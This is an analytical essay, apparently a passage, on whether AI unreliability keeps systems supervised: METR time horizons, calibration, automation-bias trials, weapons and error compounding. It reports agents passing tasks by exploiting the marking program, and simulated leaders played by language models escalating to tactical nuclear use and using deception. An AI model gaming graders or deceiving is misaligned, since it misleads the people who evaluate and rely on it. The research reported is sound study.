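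$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}},$$

where $a$ reflects how capable the agent is overall and $b$ how steeply its success falls with length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. These are measures of the difficulty of the work. An agent with a horizon of four hours may finish such a task in minutes.

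The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, at least five times its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for a consequential decision. Extending the same curves to 99% gives a time horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5 and at most about four minutes for Mythos Preview. These figures are rough, because METR did not design its tasks to measure the extreme ends of the curve, and assuming that agents fail at a constant rate per minute gives longer horizons. Still, they show how a system with a headline horizon of many hours can fail often on much shorter tasks.

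An agent may be consistently unable to do some tasks of a given length, so part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may not reflect inconsistency. Separating what an agent can do from how reliably it does it requires running the same task repeatedly.

Estimates of long time horizons are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Even with the added tasks, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with this set, which is why it gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. Some models also did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, a pattern that a steadily falling curve cannot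 fit.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure, because an agent may pass a task by exploiting the program that marks it, without doing the work. An evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and each choice gives a different horizon. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three values, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not regard the results as robust. The GAIA agents that looked up the answers posed the same problem. A cheating run may show considerable skill, but a user who wanted the work done would call the agent unreliable.

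### Whether horizons are improving

Horizons have grown much faster than the Princeton reliability scores. In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, estimated the recent growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of spending on computing.

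The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is again about tenfold a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker where the work called for judgement.

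Tasks that a computer can mark tend to be tidier than ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month. Using figures OpenAI has released about its staff's use of AI, he finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has not released comparable data, and covers only five months. Even so, the 80% horizon on real work is more relevant to the unreliability argument than the 50% horizon on a benchmark.

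The two bodies of evidence are compatible. METR's horizon rises when an agent learns to do something it could not do before. The Princeton scores are designed to exclude such gains, so they rise only if the agent becomes more consistent or better at judging its own work. An agent can progress from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and still give different answers to the same task on different days.

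### Whether models know when they are wrong

An agent that fails a fifth of the time would be much easier to use if it could identify which results were likely to be wrong. The Princeton team divided this ability into calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate on average, and discrimination means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which results to check.

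Calibration has improved a great deal. Older models often expressed high confidence in tasks they then failed, while the best calibration score is now 0.93. Claude models were particularly well calibrated, and on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested. On the airline tasks, however, Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

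Discrimination is the weaker of the two. It is scored as the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of the 15 agents scored 0.75 and the median was 0.65. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones on the airline tasks, but there was little progress on GAIA, and a few of the latest models did worse there.

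The team also checked whether users could raise the success rate by accepting only the results in which the agent was most confident. This helped with most models on GAIA. On the airline tasks, where a mistake means a wrongly cancelled flight or an incorrect refund, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than picking results at random, and their gains were modest. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models mean little, but the overall pattern is discouraging.

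These tests were easier than recognising an irreversible mistake in advance, because the agent rated its confidence after finishing, with the whole record of its work available, including any error messages. To avoid such a mistake, it would have to recognise the danger before acting. But the tests may also understate what is possible. The team only asked each agent how sure it was, since ordinary users have no other method. A developer can also train a separate system to predict failures, or look for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal calculations. These methods might detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

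Hallucination raises the same issue for plain factual questions, but the figures need care because "hallucination rate" can mean two different things. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and admits ignorance on 4. The second gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and admits ignorance on 40. The first gets more right, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 90% of the time (36 of 40 cases), compared with 27% for the second (15 of 55). Like the first model, GPT-5.5 led its rivals on tests of knowledge when it came out but was also more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

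### How much of the first premise stands

The premise that AI is unreliable holds for long or open-ended tasks and for high standards of success. No agent in the Princeton study came near 99.9% accuracy, and all of them gave mixed results on a substantial share of tasks. The premise is much weaker for short, well-defined work, where the best agents now usually succeed and seldom break a rule. AI is also quickly becoming reliable at longer tasks. Three-hour tasks were far longer than those Claude Opus 4.5 could complete with 80% reliability, but they were roughly at the limit for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated only a few months later. Anyone who says that AI is too unreliable for some purpose therefore has to specify the task length, the required success rate and the date.

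The claim that models are poor at recognising their limits has held up better. They have become good at estimating how often they fail, but they are still poor at identifying which of their answers are wrong. This part of the premise shows the least sign of progress, although the evidence only covers models up to mid-2026. A company that wanted an agent to handle easy cases alone and pass hard ones to a person could not yet rely on the agent to tell them apart.

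## Whether unreliable systems are kept under supervision

If an agent cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, people must either check everything it does or accept that some mistakes will get through. Premise 2 of the unreliability argument assumes that they will check, at least where a mistake would be serious.

The advice to keep unreliable AI systems under supervision is hardly controversial. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave it to the US government in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They write that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. A customer-service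 bot that issues refunds by itself has no such reviewer to catch the wrong ones.

But premise 2 also has to hold as a prediction about what hospitals, firms and armies will in fact do.

### Why institutions hold back

The prediction has some historical support. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will come to harm. Most of these applications rely on decades-old statistical methods and a few hand-picked variables. None use transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

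Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes settings, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. Epic's sepsis tool failed in this way. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That input made the tool look very accurate on old records. It was missing on the wards, because the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they acted.

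The list is better evidence of caution about complex models than of human supervision, because a court or an insurer can follow a simple formula without checking its results just as easily as a complicated one.

The risk of commercial loss gives firms another reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla, which they also call aggressive, was facing lawsuits but was still in business. Four companies are too few to prove much, although the loss of Cruise's licence connects poor safety to failure fairly directly.

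Courts can also hold firms liable for their systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Princeton University researchers cite the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for their agents' outputs. They also mention New York City's official chatbot, which gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question. Both cases give organisations a reason to supervise their systems, but both organisations had already let an unreliable system deal with the public.

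The clearest recent example of regulation is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

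SB 947 gives the reviewer power to stop a decision, but it is less clear that the reviewer will use it. The law does not define "primarily relies", and the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. A manager who looks at the productivity figures behind a low productivity score will probably agree with the score. The law is also narrow. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, argued for it in a statement from his office, saying that employers were increasingly using AI with "no safeguards in place". There would have been little need for the bill if firms reliably supervised such systems voluntarily.

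### People who check and still go along

A law that requires a person to look at a machine's recommendation cannot make the person think about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on incorrect advice. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models.

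*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

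Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those errors didn't affect performance on the other half, they lowered scores by about 28 points where they appeared.

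The trial was small, and a system that is wrong half the time is far worse than anything a hospital would knowingly use. Both groups also had AI advice, so the result does not show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than with none.

In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people attempted seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. A group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could ask a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

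That figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. A fairer comparison is with the unaided group: people with the chatbot were 25 points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Shaw cautioned that logic puzzles under controlled conditions do not fully represent how people use AI elsewhere.

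Professional experience also makes people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

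### Why some estimates are much lower

Other medical studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In the randomised trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%.

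The second figure is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It gave a wrong answer in 120 readings, and in at least 81 of these the pathologist had also been wrong unaided. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the AI gave wrong advice to a pathologist who had been right. In 12 of them, or at least 31%, the pathologist abandoned the correct diagnosis, so the pathologists do not seem to have been especially good at catching the AI's mistakes. They were still much better off with the system, which helped them correct 477 diagnoses, while 32 readings became less accurate for whatever reason.

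In *Stuck on Suggestions*, specialists changed their minds to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse.

The best evidence for supervision comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. The cardiologists usually noticed these, and those working with the model made fewer errors overall than those working without it. They were specialists reviewing claims in their own field, and they often described the hallucinations as mild, such as a heart abnormality not explicitly mentioned in the scan. When a cardiologist asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself.

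The size of automation bias therefore depends a great deal on the setting, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result as things that affect it. How often the system errs probably matters too. If an AI system makes an error in a proportion $e$ of cases and its supervisor catches a proportion $d$ of those errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

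$$e(1-d).$$

Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors. Errors then get through in 2% of cases. If a better system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its supervisor has grown used to its being right and catches only 20% of the errors, they get through in 0.8% of cases. Fewer errors get through only because the system makes fewer. It now works almost unsupervised, even though it still has a supervisor.

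### Fluent answers and longer ones

Language models might make automation bias worse because, unlike an aircraft warning light, they give reasons in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly in clinical reasoning.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. They showed people a model's answers to general knowledge questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

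The experiment measured belief rather than action, so it does not show that a doctor or an officer would follow a long wrong answer more often than a short one. It does suggest that part of the problem comes from how developers design the answers, and that they could reduce that part. To do so, they would need a good internal measure of the model's uncertainty in each case, which is harder to get for an agent's long tasks than for a quiz question.

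### Reviewing at volume

In most of these experiments, people had a few cases and some time to think about each, but agents can produce work much faster than people can read it. A study of 802 software developers (He et al., 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposal to change shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The merge rate stayed flat, as did the revert rate, which is the share of changes that developers later undo.

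If the same people spend the same total hours reviewing 2.09 times as many requests, each request gets 48% as much time. A team can compensate by adding reviewers, keeping each change small or having another AI system do some of the checking. That second system is also unreliable and needs supervision itself, though it may make different mistakes.

Flat revert rates are mildly reassuring. If agents were producing obviously broken code and tired reviewers were approving it, developers would soon have to undo a larger share of changes. But flat rates cannot show that review is as good as before. Suppose that 10 in every 100 requests used to be faulty, and that reviewers rejected 8 and developers noticed and reverted the other 2. If 14 in 100 are now faulty, and reviewers still reject 8 and developers still revert 2, the merge and revert rates are the same, but four hidden faults per 100 requests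 remain in the product instead of none. Security flaws are especially likely to stay hidden, since the software works normally until somebody exploits them. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change, which does not count as a revert. And even at a constant revert rate, doubling the number of changes about doubles the number that somebody has to undo.

Some users stop approving an agent's steps altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for permission before many of its actions. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and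 stepping in when something looked wrong.

That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because programmers can undo most of what it does, but it is a poor way to supervise irreversible actions, since the person may notice a mistake only afterwards. The figures also come from one company's product and do not measure how closely people were watching.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this. They regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of control that removes most of the benefit of automation. They write that in most settings, either the person ends up "acting as a rubber stamp" or the system supervised this way loses out to a less safe competitor. They favour audits, limits on access, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden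 market plunge to which high-speed trading programs are thought to have contributed.

These are good ideas, but they change the premise. Under such arrangements, AI systems take decisions without a person checking each one, and safety depends on limiting the damage a bad decision can do. Monitoring also depends on some sign that a decision needs attention. An agent's own confidence is a weak sign, as the Princeton tests showed, so the monitor has to rely on fixed rules or on unusual behaviour it can detect from outside.

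### Weapons

Military use, which Narayanan and Kapoor set aside, is the hardest case for premise 2. The extreme stakes ought to make commanders cautious, but delay can lose a battle.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that governments should ban generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, from controlling or guiding any weapon. She begins with something close to premise 1. She distinguishes skills, such as keeping a drone level, and rules, such as staying inside a set area, from the knowledge and expertise that people need when no rule covers the situation. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq put a sign in English outside a plant saying that it made baby milk. The United States bombed the plant, claiming that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still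 dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Someone deciding whether to strike had to weigh the plant's history, the chance that it had been converted and the possibility of deception, all under time pressure. Cummings thinks generative AI cannot do this, and that hallucinations would add uncertainty to a situation that already has too much.

Much of her evidence about reasoning concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model, and later models are considerably better at planning. But her argument about supervision does not depend on GPT-4. Remote operators become overloaded when they receive a lot of false information, especially if they are rushed, and they then tend to defer to the machine. A human supervisor would therefore be least useful in the fast and confusing situations where the machine is most likely to be wrong. A self-driving car can at least slow down or stop while a remote operator works out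 what to do, but a weapon closing on its target may not allow enough time for that.

Cummings records some institutional caution. When she wrote, the US military required a person to be involved in any decision to release weapons, and OpenAI had cut off a man who connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun. She also records pressure the other way. Shortly before cutting him off, OpenAI agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on detecting and responding to aerial threats. Elbaum and Panter, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, urged commanders to let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts".

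The objection she takes most seriously is that developers cannot make such systems reliable without exposing them to real conditions. Nobody knew how often self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there until the cars were on public roads. In response, she proposes building expensive physical test ranges, funding research on predicting hallucinations, and keeping the ban until that research succeeds. So she treats unreliability as a problem that might be solved. She wants a prohibition because she does not expect unreliability alone to restrain armies.

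Simulated crises give some idea of what might happen if leaders handed such decisions to language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play eight imaginary countries at once. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw.

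The models in Payne's games wrote fluently and used sophisticated strategies, including deception and reasoning about their opponents' beliefs. Their choices therefore look more like poor judgement, or perhaps good play in what they treated as a game, than like the blunders in the car-wash question. No real people were at risk, and a model trained on many war stories may continue one in the expected way. The simulations also do not test premise 2, because the researchers had already given the models command. No government is known to have given an AI system command of nuclear weapons. It is more likely that an officer would have a few minutes to act on a confident written assessment from an AI system. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his satellites, which were new and unproven, but an officer whose system had been right for years would have less reason to distrust it.

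### What competition does to supervision

A firm that wants to skip human review has to weigh what it would save against what it might lose. Let $w$ be the saving, including any business it wins by being faster, $p$ the chance that skipping review leads to an accident, $H$ the total harm from that accident, and $s$ the share of the harm that the firm itself has to pay for. On a purely financial view, the firm will drop review when

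$$w > p \times s \times H.$$

Competition raises $w$, because a firm that waits for human approval loses customers to one that doesn't. Liability and regulation work mainly by raising $s$. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American steamboat, meatpacking and garment companies once competed by neglecting safety, since other people bore the harm. These races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign that countries are rushing to adopt AI carelessly in civilian life, and argue that a country would gain little by doing so, because most of the accidents would happen at home.

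This works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so $s$ cannot rise above 0.01 whatever the courts decide. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if it had brought down civilisation first. They regard such concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents and want policy to prevent it.

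The effect of $s$ also depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. When a robotaxi hits someone, it is easy to identify whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where recommendation algorithms may have done wide social harm, but researchers still disagree about how much, and neither the market nor regulators have forced much change. An AI system that slowly weakens the security of many companies' software would be more like the social media case.

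People can also come to rely more on AI without anyone deciding to give up supervision. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum post, gives the example of a chatbot that draws on a web page. The page's writer used another chatbot to summarise a report on a model, and programmers wrote that model with an AI assistant. Such chains fail all the time but are still useful enough for people to build on. Researchers at Princeton University raise the same concern about agents that use each other's outputs, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point and is hard to trace. A person who checks only the final result may have no practical way to find the mistake.

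Premise 2 is therefore most believable where mistakes show up quickly, the organisation responsible bears the consequences, and the decision can wait for an expert. Medical devices, airliners and self-driving cars mostly meet those conditions, and adoption in such fields has been slow. The premise is weakest where agents produce more than people can read, where harm is delayed or falls on people outside the organisation, and where a rival gains by moving first. For catastrophic risk, the premise also has to hold for the least careful organisation that controls a dangerous decision. The caution of hospitals and airlines is poor evidence of how that organisation would behave.

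## How errors add up over long tasks and how they are corrected

If a careless organisation does leave an AI system alone with a dangerous decision, the unreliability argument can still rely on another reading of premise 2, that the system would fail. Causing a catastrophe would take a long series of actions, and a system that makes occasional mistakes will probably make one along the way.

Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the plan. As with repeated attempts at a single task, the chance that every step succeeds is

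$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it completes the 100-step plan about 90% of the time and the 1,000-step plan about 37% of the time. A small gain in accuracy therefore allows much longer plans. The success rate falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow, because improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a model's score.

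Yann LeCun applied the same formula to the tokens of a language model's answer. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun accepted that training could make $e$ smaller but thought the problem would remain as long as models produced answers one token at a time. He called such models "doomed" in his slides for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

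In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The algebra assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, yet language models often write working programs that are far longer. For a program of 10,000 tokens to be right half the time, the error rate would have to be about 0.007% per token, so either fatal errors are very rare or models can recover from most of their errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

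### The half-life model

The formula is more plausible for whole tasks than for tokens. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

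$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}.$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives the 80% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three periods has roughly a 51% chance of getting through all three. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's tasks, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days.

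Ord thought such a pattern most likely arose because long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and because agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the first reading of premise 2 would have good support. The table compares the model's predictions with METR's measurements.

| | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
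| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5.

### Why the prediction was wrong for Opus 4.5

Some of the gap may be noise. METR's statement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. At the bottom of that range, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27 minutes. METR later put the 50% horizon at 320 minutes using a larger task set, which supports the original high estimate of about 289 minutes, although the two sets share most of their tasks.

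The way METR fits its curve also lowers the 80% horizon. Its logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few stray failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's code also flattened the curves slightly. The 27-minute figure predates the correction, but even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be well below 93 minutes.

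Another possibility is that agents fail less often as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to describe how the risk of failure or death changes with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls over time if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. Yet a value of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which closes only about three quarters of the gap. Ord had expected the model to have a lower value, closer to the human one, and was "pretty puzzled" that it did not.

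Such a falling curve can also arise when the failure rate within each task is constant but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 38 minutes from the 50% horizon, even though the agent has an exact half-life on every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

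There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Jonas Moss estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task nearly five times as long. Some of that spread comes from poor estimates of how long people take. A commenter on a forum post about Opus 4.5 noted that the model solved only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, most of which concerned cybersecurity, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours.

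Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the fitted 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. If an agent fails at a constant rate, it is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. If its failure rate falls as it works, it is more likely to complete the two-hour task, because it is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first.

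Zhao made this comparison with METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising rate. A rising rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. The finding depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

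GPT-5's success rate was not close to 50% on most tasks near its time horizon. If most failures came from chance slips adding up, it would have been close to 50% on nearly all of them. Length matters, but a plan may also fail because it contains a step the agent consistently cannot do. The simple formula therefore underestimates the chance of success for long plans made of familiar steps and overestimates it for short plans that include a step the agent cannot do.

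The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that each part of a long plan would need. Hamilton's curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers have long known how to stop small errors from adding up. In the 1950s, computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in a 1956 paper that a machine made of unreliable parts could keep its overall error rate low however large it grew, as long as each part failed rarely enough and the failures were independent. One of his methods was to perform every operation several times and take the majority result.

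Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time on a question with two possible answers. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong if exactly two votes are wrong or all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

With three votes, the error falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with five it falls to about 0.9%. The effect on a long plan is much larger. A system with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it takes a majority of three at each step, the error rate per step drops to about 0.03% and the chance of completing the plan rises to 97%, but each step has to be run three times.

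Voting works only if the votes are usually right and their errors are independent. When each vote is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Shared errors also limit how much voting can help. Suppose each vote is wrong 10% of the time, and half of that error comes from a misunderstanding that affects every vote alike, while the rest is independent. Three votes then reduce the error to 5.8% and five votes to 5.1%, but no number of votes can bring it below 5%.

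Language models share many errors. The four assistants that recommended walking to the car wash came from four different companies, and a vote among them would have produced the same wrong answer. Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which all runs of a model on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some of that agreement is on correct answers, but voting would not have solved any of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

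### Checking the work and going back

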